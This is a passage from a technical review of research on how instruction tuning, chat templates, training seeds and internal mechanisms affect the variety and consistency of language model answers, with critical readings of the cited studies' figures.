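The spread changed by less than 0.06 on 12 of the 15 tasks, so something other than written reasoning kept the answers alike. Accuracy did change, falling from 93% to 75% on the school mathematics problems.

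Spread rose on all three summary tasks, and for the Reddit posts it nearly returned to the base model's level. This contradicts the researchers' conclusion that variety did not recover on any task. The summaries also got worse. A judge model had preferred 98% of Think's news summaries to the reference summaries, but only 50% of those written without reasoning. Some of the added variety is therefore probably variation among poor summaries.

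A model always trained with a full reasoning section has also had no training with an empty one. The comparison covers only final answers, so it would miss any reasoning that varied a great deal from run to run but still led to similar replies.

### Fewer wrong answers and fewer kinds of right answer

A model's answers become less varied when it stops making mistakes, and that loss of variety is desirable. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from the loss of variety among good answers by measuring the spread among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones. They used six tasks where a program can check the result.

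On GSM8K, the spread over all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in Think, and the spread over correct answers fell from 0.135 to 0.050. The drop for correct answers (0.085) was about 70% as large as the drop for all answers (0.121). So most of the decline on this task came from less variety in how correct solutions were presented, though the removal of errors also contributed.

The share varies widely between tasks. The researchers report under 10% for HumanEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics and 83% for IFEval, which tests whether replies follow formatting instructions. The order of the tasks is more reliable than the exact shares, because the researchers' average figures imply 70% for Think on GSM8K, which is above the range they report for mathematics. The HumanEval share is also based on only the few problems that the base model solved at least twice in 16 attempts.

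Majority voting, which takes the most common of the 16 answers as the final one, raised the base model's score on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, because its wrong answers varied while its correct answers agreed. Think gained only 0.4 points, because its 16 answers were nearly always the same.

On TruthfulQA, majority voting lowered the score of every model tested, including the base model. The questions tend to elicit popular misconceptions, and the most common answer was often the misconception.

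### Similar answers that contradict each other

The study included a direct, if rough, measure of contradiction. A classifier read pairs of answers and estimated the probability that one follows from the other and the probability that one contradicts the other. The contradiction score is

1 − average of (P(follows) − P(contradicts))

It is 0 if every answer implies all the others, and above 1 if contradiction outweighs agreement.

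PRISM, whose prompts include many contested topics, gives the clearest evidence that answers can become much more alike in topic and general sense and still tend to conflict. Think and Instruct had almost the same spread, 0.091 and 0.090, less than a quarter of the base model's 0.408. But Think's contradiction score was 1.04, only slightly below the base model's 1.09, while Instruct's was 0.95. A user who asked Think about reclining a plane seat could get two replies with the same structure that mention the same considerations and reach opposite verdicts.

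Karouzos and colleagues describe this as contradiction despite "converged phrasing", but repeated words do not explain the similarity. Their count of distinct word sequences on PRISM, adjusted for length, rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.74 for Think. The base model's low figure may partly reflect repetition within each answer, because the count pools the text of all 16 answers. The embeddings were presumably similar because the answers shared a structure and made the same points.

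The contradiction score also has weaknesses. An average of 1.04 could come from a mix of strong contradictions and agreement, or from many pairs of largely unrelated statements. The classifier compares answers sentence by sentence in order, so it may miss agreement between two replies that make the same points in a different order. It also doesn't distinguish between a model that takes both sides to represent different views and one that does so because it has no settled answer.

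Instruct was not always more consistent than Think. On WildBench, a collection of real user requests, Instruct's spread had fallen by 65%, but its contradiction score was 1.05, about the same as the base model's 1.06.

### Random numbers and guessing games

A narrow answer distribution is easy to detect on tasks that call for unpredictable answers. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four instruction-tuned versions of it. Three come from the Tulu 3 recipe, which applies SFT, DPO and RL in turn, and the fourth is Meta's chat model.

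Each model was asked for a random integer from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 usable answers. The base model chose fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 7. All the tuned versions chose 7 far more often, and Meta's chat model chose it most of the time. Here training strengthened a preference that the base model already had, whereas text-davinci-002 favored 97 even though davinci did not.

When the models listed ten random numbers in a single reply, the totals for each number were much more even than in separate runs. But the tuned models avoided repeats, as people tend to do. Their lists most often had no repeated numbers, while lists from the base model and a true random generator most often had three repeats. A model that gives the same number in nearly every separate run can therefore still produce a varied list when its earlier choices are in its context.

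West and Potts also had the models play rock-paper-scissors and a hiding game against an opponent that could see the probability the model gave each move. The opponent always countered the most likely move, so a predictable player lost. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for the versions with 70 billion weights.

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors | Hiding game |
|---|---|---|
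| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71 |
| Base model | −15 | 51 |
| After SFT | −21 | 6 |
| After DPO | −34 | −30 |
| After RL | −34 | −34 |

SFT did more damage than DPO in the hiding game but less in rock-paper-scissors, and RL changed little in either. These results and those from Olmo 3 make it unlikely that one stage is always responsible. In the opinion experiment by Liu and colleagues, models still gave varied answers after SFT and became much more certain with DPO or RL, whereas Think had already lost nearly all the variety it would lose by the end of SFT.

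The tuned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, but the base model did not show this pattern. At times the largest Meta chat model gave almost all the probability to one move. So even within a game, how much a tuned model's answer varied depended on the preceding text.

### How the chat template changes the answers

West and Potts gave each model its usual prompt format, so the tuned models received a chat template and the base model presumably did not. A chat template wraps the user's request in markers that show who is speaking and where the model's reply begins. Developers add these markers during instruction tuning. A comparison between a base model and a chat model can therefore change both the prompt and the weights.

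In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) kept the weights fixed and changed only the template. They gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests, once in the full template and once as plain text, at a temperature of 1. On story and common-sense tasks, they measured the distance between the embeddings of ten answers to each of 512 prompts. On three open-ended tasks, they generated 1,024 answers and measured how evenly these were spread over topics, places or book titles.

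The plain request gave more varied answers in 41 of 45 comparisons, with exceptions such as travel for a Tulu model. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the plain request doubled the spread on one set of short stories from 0.19 to 0.38. When a model invented a random news item, the full template led overwhelmingly to science stories, while the plain request also produced sport, health and politics.

The researchers then replaced the template's real markers with meaningless ones in the same layout, which increased variety only modestly. Removing all the markers but keeping the words "user" and "assistant" increased it more, though not as much as removing the whole template. A chat-like layout seems to be enough to make the model answer as it did in training.

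More varied answers are not always better. Without a template, an instruction-tuned model may follow the user's request less closely, and Yun and colleagues found that a familiar format matters for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Their diversity measures don't account for whether an unusual answer is good.

These results limit what one can conclude from the Olmo 3 study. Karouzos and colleagues state that the loss of variety can't be addressed at inference time alone, but the only inference-time change they tested was removing the reasoning. Yun and colleagues recovered a good deal of variety by using a different prompt with the same weights. Training determines how a model responds to each kind of prompt, and the narrow answers that users see may occur mainly with prompts in the chat format.

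### When a different prompt doesn't help

After training, some answers are hard to get from a model even on request. Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of cultural disagreements and saved checkpoints throughout. With SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Over the course of training, they also got worse at arguing for the other side when instructed to.

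The researchers tested whether the models ignored the instruction or no longer understood it. They showed a model two answers, described one point of view, and asked which answer expressed it. On most questions where a model failed to take the requested side, it also failed to recognise that side's answer. Additional training on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost ability and left the models' usual answers mostly unchanged.

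Free-form replies stayed varied later into training than multiple-choice answers did. Some checkpoints that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in a free-form reply. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate the range of answers a model would give in conversation.

### Models that vary too much

All the comparisons so far treat the base model as the standard for variety, which is convenient but arbitrary. A base model's answers may vary because it knows several good ones or because it makes many mistakes. Skobelev and colleagues used people as the standard instead. They measured the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

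C = Σ p_i²

where p_i is the probability of answer i. If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4, C is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so two runs disagree 48% of the time. Dividing a model's collision probability by that of a human population gives a ratio R. A value above 1 means that the model repeats itself more often than two people would agree, and a value below 1 means that it varies more than people do.

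The researchers tested four small models from the Gemma and Qwen families, which they call base models even though all four were already instruction-tuned. Each model answered questions from three opinion surveys as a member of a described group, such as people of a certain age and region. Three of the models were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, came closest to the human level.

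The pattern changed when the models wrote programs. Exact matches between whole programs are rare, so the researchers compared their structure. Both Gemma models wrote programs that were more alike than people's submissions for the same problem, while both Qwen models wrote programs that were less alike. The lowest ratio was 0.74. So an instruction-tuned model can be too uniform on one task and too varied on another.

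They then fine-tuned the models on real people's answers. After about 3,000 survey examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. Fine-tuning also moved all four models closer to the human level on the programs, whether they had started above or below it.

The theory behind the experiment explains why SFT on enough human answers should make a model repeat itself about as often as people agree. If p is the human distribution and q the model's, the gap between their collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from p to q. A divergence of 0.01, for example, limits the gap to 0.1. SFT makes the human answers more probable under the model, which reduces the divergence and so lowers this limit.

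Small datasets can have the opposite effect. Qwen3.5-2B started close to the human level on the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American opinion, but early fine-tuning raised its ratio to 2.22 before more data lowered it. One reason is that chance errors in training make a model more repetitive on average. Suppose people split 50/50, and two training runs on small samples give "yes" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The average is correct, but two answers from either model match 58% of the time instead of 50%. Skobelev and colleagues measured this effect in thousands of very small models trained on artificial languages. They also measured systematic errors, which can raise or lower the ratio.

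A ratio of 1 doesn't mean the answers are right or even that they match people's views. If 70% of people say "yes" and the model says "yes" 30% of the time, both have a collision probability of 0.58. Matching the spread of human answers suits a researcher simulating a survey, but a user asking for advice about a flight would probably prefer a model that is more consistent than the public.

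## Experiments that train the same model more than once

Most comparisons of training stages use one model per stage, which isn't enough to tell how typical each result is. If DPO cuts the variety of a model's answers by a third, a second run of DPO from the same starting model might cut it by half or hardly at all. The answers themselves could also differ between runs. If 98% of one model's answers are that reclining a plane seat is rude, another model trained by the same recipe might answer just as consistently that reclining is acceptable.

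*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) shows how a single run per setting can mislead. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights once on each of four amounts of data, and its error score fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the data grew. When they retrained it on each amount with three new seeds, the four average scores lay between 0.0397 and 0.0407, so the apparent benefit of more data came from the original choice of seed.

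### What a new training seed changes

A training seed sets the order of the examples and usually the starting values of any weights that training adds. In RL, it may also set the random draws used to generate the model's answers during training. When researchers change only the seed, the base model, the examples, the labellers' comparisons and the settings stay the same. Labellers may have disagreed about those comparisons, but every run uses the same record of their choices, so new labelling noise can't explain why the runs differ.

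Very small random differences seem to be enough to make training runs produce different models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) pretrained small models five times with new initial weights, five times with a new order of the text, and five times with both. The standard deviation of the final prediction error was 0.0076 with new weights, 0.0072 with a new order and 0.0082 with both. If the two effects were independent and additive, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. Five models per group allow only rough estimates, but they suggest that either kind of disturbance grows during training until it produces nearly the full spread.

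Training again with the same seed doesn't guarantee the same model either. *LODESTAR* (2026) uses RL to improve how a fixed language model selects answers. Repeating a run with the same seed changed the average score by 0.0010, presumably because of numerical nondeterminism during training. The standard deviation across three different seeds was 0.0054.

The variation researchers can measure also depends on which training stages they repeat. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated only the last stage, using three seeds and the same partly trained model, and reported accuracies from 67.2% to 69.2%. The paper notes that this range doesn't cover variation in the full training process. All three models share any random effects from the earlier stages, so comparing them can't reveal those effects.

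### Swapping the instruction data of two models

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky tested whether a model's cognitive biases come from its pretraining, its instruction data or chance. They used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's developers had chosen Tulu-2, a curated set of conversations, as its instruction dataset, while T5's had chosen Flan, which combines more than 1,000 language tasks. They trained each base model on each dataset with three random seeds, producing 12 models.

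OLMo trained on Flan should behave like T5 trained on Flan if biases come from the instruction data, and like OLMo trained on Tulu-2 if they come from pretraining.

The researchers measured 32 biases, most of them by comparing answers to a neutral question and to a version designed to trigger the bias. In the test for anchoring, the model plays a manager who decides what share of the testing equipment to assign to a project. One version first asks whether the share will be more than 74%, and a biased model picks a higher number than in the neutral version. Scores run from −1 to 1. Zero means the two versions got the same answers on average, and a positive score means they differed in the way people's answers tend to.

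The framing effect is the bias most relevant to inconsistent answers, because it is a change in a model's answer caused by rewording. For example, a model shows it by preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. The table gives the framing scores of all 12 models.

| Base model and instruction data | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo on Tulu-2 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
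| OLMo on Flan | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| T5 on Flan | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| T5 on Tulu-2 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

The averages changed a lot with the base model but hardly at all with the dataset. The seed also mattered. Of the three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 with different seeds, one was only about half as sensitive to framing as the other two, although all three scored 45% or 46% on a test of general knowledge.

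For some biases, changing the seed reversed the direction of the bias. The same three OLMo models scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. Itzhak and colleagues call the variation across seeds moderate, which is fair in absolute terms. Averaged over the 32 biases, the standard deviation across seeds was about 0.10 for OLMo on Tulu-2 and 0.13 for T5 on Flan. But most of the biases were also small, with an average distance from zero of only about 0.1, so for a typical bias, the score of one fine-tuned model is a poor guide to what the recipe tends to produce.

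### Why the researchers credit pretraining

To compare patterns of bias, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between points. Models with the same base model were on average 11% closer together than models with different ones. The figure was 4% for models that shared only their instruction data and about 1% for random groups. When the researchers shuffled the group labels 100 times, grouping by base model put models closer together than at least 95% of the shuffles did. Grouping by instruction data did so only in a finer comparison that used scores for thousands of individual scenarios.

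The clearest result was for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is. On logically valid arguments, all six OLMo models had negative scores and all six T5 models had positive scores, regardless of their training dataset.

This is good evidence that the base model mattered more than the choice between these two datasets, but weaker evidence about pretraining text, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on six models that other groups had made from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, which are more alike than OLMo and T5. Each group had used either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Sorting the six models by base model again worked better than sorting them by instruction data.

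The Llama2 and Mistral check also helps with a problem in the main experiment. To save computing power, the researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the base model's weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of weights, the smallest version they tried trains about 3% as many numbers. A method that changes a model less may leave more of the base model's behaviour in place, which would bias the experiment towards the conclusion that pretraining dominates. The six outside models were fully fine-tuned, so LoRA can't explain their grouping. However, six models from different groups are a small and uncontrolled sample.

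LoRA appears to have affected the results. The average scores of the retrained models correlated with those of the developers' own fully fine-tuned versions at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. These correlations, which the researchers call strong, mean that the retrained averages account for only about a quarter to a third of the variance in the originals' scores. On the framing effect, the original T5 model scored 0.44 and the original OLMo model 0.35, so the wide gap in the table disappears and the order of the two models reverses. The researchers also cut the Flan dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000, which may have contributed to the differences.

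Three seeds per combination are also too few to tell a rare outcome from a common one. If one run in ten reverses a bias, a set of three runs will include no reversals 73% of the time.

The experiment compared the effect of the base model with the effect of the example answers used to tune it. The controlled training didn't use labellers' comparisons or a reward model, so the experiment can't show whether preference training would override a base model's biases. It also used only one pretraining run of each base model, so it can't separate the influence of the pretraining text from chance variation in that run.

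*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 small models. Refusal rates, corrected for sampling noise, correlated at 0.984 across post-training seeds and at 0.811 across pretraining seeds. Some apparent effects of a base model's data may therefore be due to its random seed in pretraining.

### When the training seed and the temperature both vary

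A retrained model may seem different from the original only because its sampled answers differ. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues measured the effects of both retraining and sampling. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion on two harmless instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five random seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They scored harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled.

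At temperature zero, differences between the five models come almost entirely from the training seed. At a temperature of 0.7, random sampling adds to these differences. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through Dolly, the score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed, a gap of about 40 of the 440 requests.

The training seed probably didn't cause all of that gap. Fraser and colleagues also tested single models five times each at temperature 0.7, and the scores varied even though the weights stayed the same. If a model had a 78% chance of fulfilling each request, the highest and lowest of five scores would typically differ by about 5 points through luck alone. This figure would be smaller for real requests, because their chances vary and many are closer to 0 or 1. The 9-point gap is also the widest of many ranges, so a typical pair of retrained models would differ by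 less.

Fine-tuning raised harmfulness in every case, whatever the seed, but the size of the increase varied from seed to seed. The paper describes the starting models as instruction-tuned but links to their base versions, so part of the increase may come from learning to follow requests at all. The effect of temperature was less certain. Llama's average score was higher at 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that someone who had trained only one model might have concluded the opposite.

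An experiment with RL gives a clearer idea of how much sampling can contribute. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 1,023 mathematics problems with five seeds. They listed the problems that each model solved in at most 10% of its attempts, then measured how far two lists overlapped:

overlap = problems on both lists / problems on at least one list

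With 32 attempts per problem, lists from different training seeds had an overlap of 0.751. When the researchers tested one fixed model twice, the overlap was still only 0.798. Testing the same model again therefore produced about 81% as much mismatch as comparing different models (0.202 against 0.249).

Most of the problems that moved on or off the lists were close to the 10% threshold, where one or two lucky attempts determine whether a problem is listed. The 81% figure therefore applies only to this way of sorting problems. Still, anyone who retrains a model and samples each answer once or twice could easily mistake random variation between samples for an effect of retraining.

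### Models with equal accuracy that give different answers

Two models that each get 85% of a set of yes/no questions right may make exactly the same mistakes or disagree on up to 30% of the questions. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) compared retrained models question by question in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*.

Researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older model that assigns labels instead of writing answers, on 13 language tasks, using five random seeds for each task. The model picks its label without a random draw, so temperature has no effect. For each pair of seeds, they counted how often the two models gave the same label, then averaged over the ten pairs.

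On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, average accuracy was 85% and varied by less than half a percentage point, but two models disagreed on 5% of the questions. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, average accuracy was 68% and varied by less than 3 points, but two models disagreed on 21% of the questions.

One of the paper's main examples can't be right as printed. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same, the average accuracy is 90%, but the paper reports that two models were both correct on only 52% of the items. Two models that are each right about 90% of the time must both be right on at least about 80% of the items. The figures for BoolQ and WiC are consistent and are enough to support the general point.

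RoBERTa is very different from a chat assistant, but newer models show the same effect. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, models that differed only in their seed disagreed on 16 to 32 of 1,000 predictions, and predictions for 6.2% of the items changed with the seed at least once in the series. Predictions changed less than they did for WiC, and the difference may be due to the task as much as the model.

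When a provider retrains its model, an unchanged benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the new model will answer a particular question as the old one did.

### Larger models

Large models can also be sensitive to the seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune a Qwen model with about 35 billion weights to reason in Greek. With greedy decoding, three seeds gave average scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The gap of 7.7 points was larger than the effect of any change in data or recipe that they had measured.

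Formatting may explain part of the drop. In the low-scoring run, the model failed to write the requested final answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the other runs. But a new seed can also change the model's verdicts. In one configuration, the share of true statements that the model recognised as true fell from 84.7% to 17.3% because it had started to answer "unknown" instead.

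Other behaviour was stable. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning was between 132 and 152 words long. Kirouane and Petrocheilos acknowledge that three runs can establish little. They estimate the standard deviation at 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

*Tulu 3* (2024) reports that the seed noticeably changed the average score after SFT in models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The best-scoring run at each size became the final SFT model. A published model can therefore be one of several training runs, chosen for its average benchmark score, and its answer to any one question depends partly on which run was chosen.

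### Whether reinforcement learning makes retrained models more alike

Repeated RL runs have so far given steadier scores. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), researchers trained models to write code, using three seeds per setting. After training, the standard deviation of the success rate was at most half a percentage point for models with 32 billion weights and about 0.7 to 1 point for models with 7 billion. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports three long runs of a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics, in which the success rate the model was projected to reach varied by about 0.02.

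But these are averages over many problems. Two models that each solve 62% of a test could fail on largely different problems, and neither paper's seed comparison rules this out.

Mathematics and code also have right answers that the reward pulls every run towards, whereas the seat question has no right answer. If a reward model scores "yes" and "no" almost equally, separate runs may settle on different verdicts, much as nearly every run settled on a single number when GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded two numbers equally. When developers also retrain the reward model, its seed is another source of difference. Stable scores on verifiable tasks are therefore a poor guide to how retrained chat models would answer contested questions.

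Retraining probably also changes individual answers in large models trained with RL. The same effect appears in an old classifier and in a recent model with 35 billion weights, and RL adds its own random draws to training. But disagreement figures such as 5% or 21% shouldn't be applied to a leading chat assistant, because most of the question-by-question evidence comes from small models or from SFT and DPO, often with LoRA.

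These experiments also don't show how much the training seed affects the variation in a model's answers when it is asked the same question repeatedly. Almost all of them compare scores or single answers, and a score doesn't show whether a model answers "yes" with probability 0.6 or 0.98. To measure the seed's effect, researchers would have to train a model several times with the full RL recipe, then ask every copy the same contested questions many times at the same temperature.

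## Evidence from token probabilities and internal activations

Anyone who can run a model themselves can find out how much its answers vary by reading the probability of every possible next token, which is faster than asking the same question hundreds of times. West and Potts did this for rock-paper-scissors, adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that stand for the same move. The base models tended to give their most likely move a probability of about 0.5, whereas a perfectly unpredictable player would give each move a probability of one third.

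### Measuring uncertainty with entropy

Entropy turns a set of probabilities into one number:

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

where p_i is the probability of option i. H is 0 if one option is certain, and it grows as the probabilities become more even. If a model answers the question about reclining a plane seat with a single token, "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with 0.4, then H = 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.4 × 0.916 = 0.673. For probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, H is only 0.098. Raising e to the power H gives the number of equally likely options with the same entropy, which is 1.96 in the first case and 1.10 in the second.

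Longer replies complicate this, because a model can spread probability over several phrasings of the same answer. Suppose a model gives probability 0.245 to each of four phrasings of "yes" and 0.02 to one phrasing of "no". The entropy over whole replies is 1.46, more than twice that of the 0.6/0.4 model. Yet two runs contradict each other only 4% of the time, compared with 48% for the 0.6/0.4 model.

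Semantic entropy, a measure by Farquhar and colleagues, captures how much a model's answers differ in meaning, ignoring differences in phrasing. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) calculates it by sampling ten answers at a temperature of 1. A second program then groups answers that imply each other. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups' shares of the answers, so six answers of "yes" and four of "no" give 0.673 however the model phrased them.

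Ten samples are too few to detect rare contradictions reliably. A model that outputs "no" 2% of the time and "yes" otherwise will produce ten "yes" answers in a row 82% of the time, giving a semantic entropy of zero. The grouping rule is also strict. "Yes" and "Yes, unless you ask first" count as different meanings because they don't imply each other, even though a user might not call them inconsistent.

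*The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports a large fall in a similar score after instruction tuning. It sampled ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B. The average score was 2.158 for the base version and 0.832 for the tuned one. Ten entirely different answers would score 2.303. Some of the fall is probably a loss of variety in wording, because the study grouped answers by shared pairs of words and could put two phrasings of the same opinion in different groups. The comparison also treats all training after pretraining as a single step.

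### Finding the tokens where an answer branches

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for single tokens that can change a model's final answer. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on seven tasks with about 30 questions each. The model first wrote one answer by greedy decoding. At every position in that answer, the researchers took up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 new endings from each. A second model extracted the final answer from each ending. The researchers then weighted these answers by the token probabilities to get an answer distribution for every position. The method used about a million tokens per question.

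In one case, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until the 34th token, where greedy decoding produced "Mia". After that, nearly every ending gave Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. Confidence in the final answer was about 40% at the first token and almost 100% at the last, so a tester who checked only the last token would have missed the earlier uncertainty.

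Some branching tokens were less obvious, such as an opening bracket in a mathematics problem. The table shows the share of questions where a statistical test found at least one abrupt change in the answer distribution.

| Task | Questions with an abrupt change |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 43% |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% |
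| Multiple-choice mathematics (AQuA) | 30% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 27% |
| Short stories with two permitted endings | 7% |
| A simple yes/no puzzle about coin flips | 0% |

The researchers intervened on the text by changing one token while keeping the model fixed, and the conclusion changed. This explains how two particular answers come to differ, since a random draw (or numerical noise, if two tokens are nearly tied) can select a different token in each run.

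With only 30 endings per token, though, chance alone moves an answer's share by about 9 percentage points if its true share is 50%. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeated the analysis with 200 endings per token, using 100 general-knowledge questions and two models with 8 billion weights, Llama 3 Instruct and a reasoning model from DeepSeek. Most of the jitter between neighbouring tokens disappeared, but the sharp branches remained. Repeated estimates converged at the rate expected from sampling error alone. The 2024 paper had described GPT-3.5's behaviour as considerably more chaotic than its confident answers suggest. The newer data favour a less chaotic picture, in which a few tokens strongly affect the answer and most barely do.

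Neither study tested a base model, so their results don't show whether instruction tuning creates branching tokens, removes them, or just changes the probabilities at each one.

### Counting plausible continuations

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, did compare base and instruction-tuned models. Their measure, the branching factor, is

B = exp(average entropy per token)

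or roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. They sampled 50 answers per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on tasks that included exam questions, news and stories. The base models' branching factor was typically two to five times as high as that of the tuned models. At the start of an answer the gap could reach a factor of ten, for example 12 against 1.2.

Two features of the design probably widen the gap. The researchers used top-p sampling with p set to 0.9, which removes all variation when one token has at least 90% of the probability. They also used chat templates for the tuned models, and Yun and colleagues found that such templates reduce variety even when the weights stay the same.

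The branching factor measures how many wordings are likely, so it can't be used to tell whether any of them contradict each other. Over 100 tokens, a factor of 1.2 still allows about 83 million equally likely texts (1.2^100).

In both base and tuned models, the branching factor usually fell as the answer grew longer. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the start of an answer with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then fell again in both kinds of model. Since only the text had changed, this suggests that the range of likely next tokens narrows because models condition on what they have already written, whatever their training.

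A second intervention tested whether a typical assistant's opening is enough to narrow a base model's output. The base version of Llama 3 70B wrote the answers, but wherever its top token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied one word. The branching factor dropped, and most of the supplied words came early in the answer. The researchers propose that instruction tuning mainly steers a model towards openings such as "Sure", after which the base model's probabilities are already narrow. The result fits that idea, but the small model's words were used where the base model was least certain, so the method itself may have caused some of the drop.

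Decoding settings should matter less when a model has fewer plausible tokens to choose from. On science and mathematics exam questions, moving from cautious to unrestricted sampling cut the accuracy of Llama 3 70B by 19% in the base version and by 3% in the tuned one. The paper summarises the loss for tuned models as under 10%, but it reports a 20% loss for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, compared with 31% for the base version.

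The paper also argues, less convincingly, that a DeepSeek model had committed itself to one line of reasoning. Its evidence is that accuracy fell sharply when the model discarded everything after the 25th or 200th token of its answer and sampled a new ending. But a new ending comes from the same probabilities as the old one. If the settings and the choice of openings were the same, average accuracy should not have changed, so something else in the setup must have differed.

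### Neurons that act like a temperature setting

A language model calculates token probabilities at the end of a series of layers. Each layer produces lists of numbers called activations, and a neuron is a single unit that contributes to those lists. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* how a few neurons in the final layer control the entropy of the token probabilities.

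Just before computing the token scores, the model rescales its final activations to a standard size. Entropy neurons add large amounts to parts of these activations that have almost no direct effect on the scores. The rescaling then shrinks the other parts, which brings the scores closer together but mostly preserves their order. Halving every score has the same effect as setting the temperature to 2.

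The researchers tested this by intervening on a neuron, fixing it at its average value and recomputing the output. In GPT-2 Small, fixing one neuron while the model processed repeated text cut the entropy of the output by up to 70%. The neuron normally lowers the model's confidence, which limits the damage when a confident prediction is wrong. The researchers also found similar neurons in models with up to 7 billion weights.

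Instruction tuning might therefore make a model more certain by altering these neurons. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified ten entropy neurons in each of several base models and in their tuned versions. The lists largely overlapped, and the neurons' weights had similar properties before and after tuning. The paper concludes that entropy neurons can't explain the change in confidence. That conclusion is too strong, because the study compared weights without switching any neuron off. The same neuron could fire more or less often after tuning if earlier layers had changed.

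A later study found a broader mechanism. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) show that models have a single direction in their final activations that represents how common each token is in ordinary text. The token probabilities then take the form

p(token) ∝ (frequency of token)^λ × (support from the context)

where λ measures how far the model falls back on common tokens. It is high when the context gives few clues and drops as the context becomes informative.

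Directly reducing λ to 65% of its normal value in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct removed 14% of its errors on 1,536 school mathematics problems under greedy decoding, while equally large changes in a random direction only did harm. In a problem about sharing biscuits at a party, the word "invited" had a probability of 16%, but a comma was more likely, and the model left the host out of the count. With λ reduced, "invited" became the most likely option and the model answered correctly. An internal adjustment can therefore change which continuation the model chooses, with no change to the prompt or sampling seed. The benefit was less certain elsewhere, since only two of nine models improved by a statistically significant amount.

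Of 13 models with further training in reasoning or mathematics, 12 had a lower λ than their base models. This part of the evidence is correlational. The 13 models' training methods included imitation of larger models, continued training on mathematical text and RL, so a lower λ doesn't seem to require training on labellers' comparisons.

### Predicting variation before the first token

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a question would have high or low semantic entropy. Each probe's score was the chance that it ranked a random high-entropy question above a random low-entropy one, so guessing would score 0.5. Probes that used activations from near the end of a finished answer scored between 0.7 and 0.95. Probes that used activations from the last token of the question, before the model had written anything,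 scored only slightly lower.

Question type explains some of the high scores. One of the four question sets contains many yes/no questions, which allow few different answers, so a probe can do well there just by recognising them. As a check, the researchers took another set and added to each question a passage containing its answer. The model's semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions also fell.

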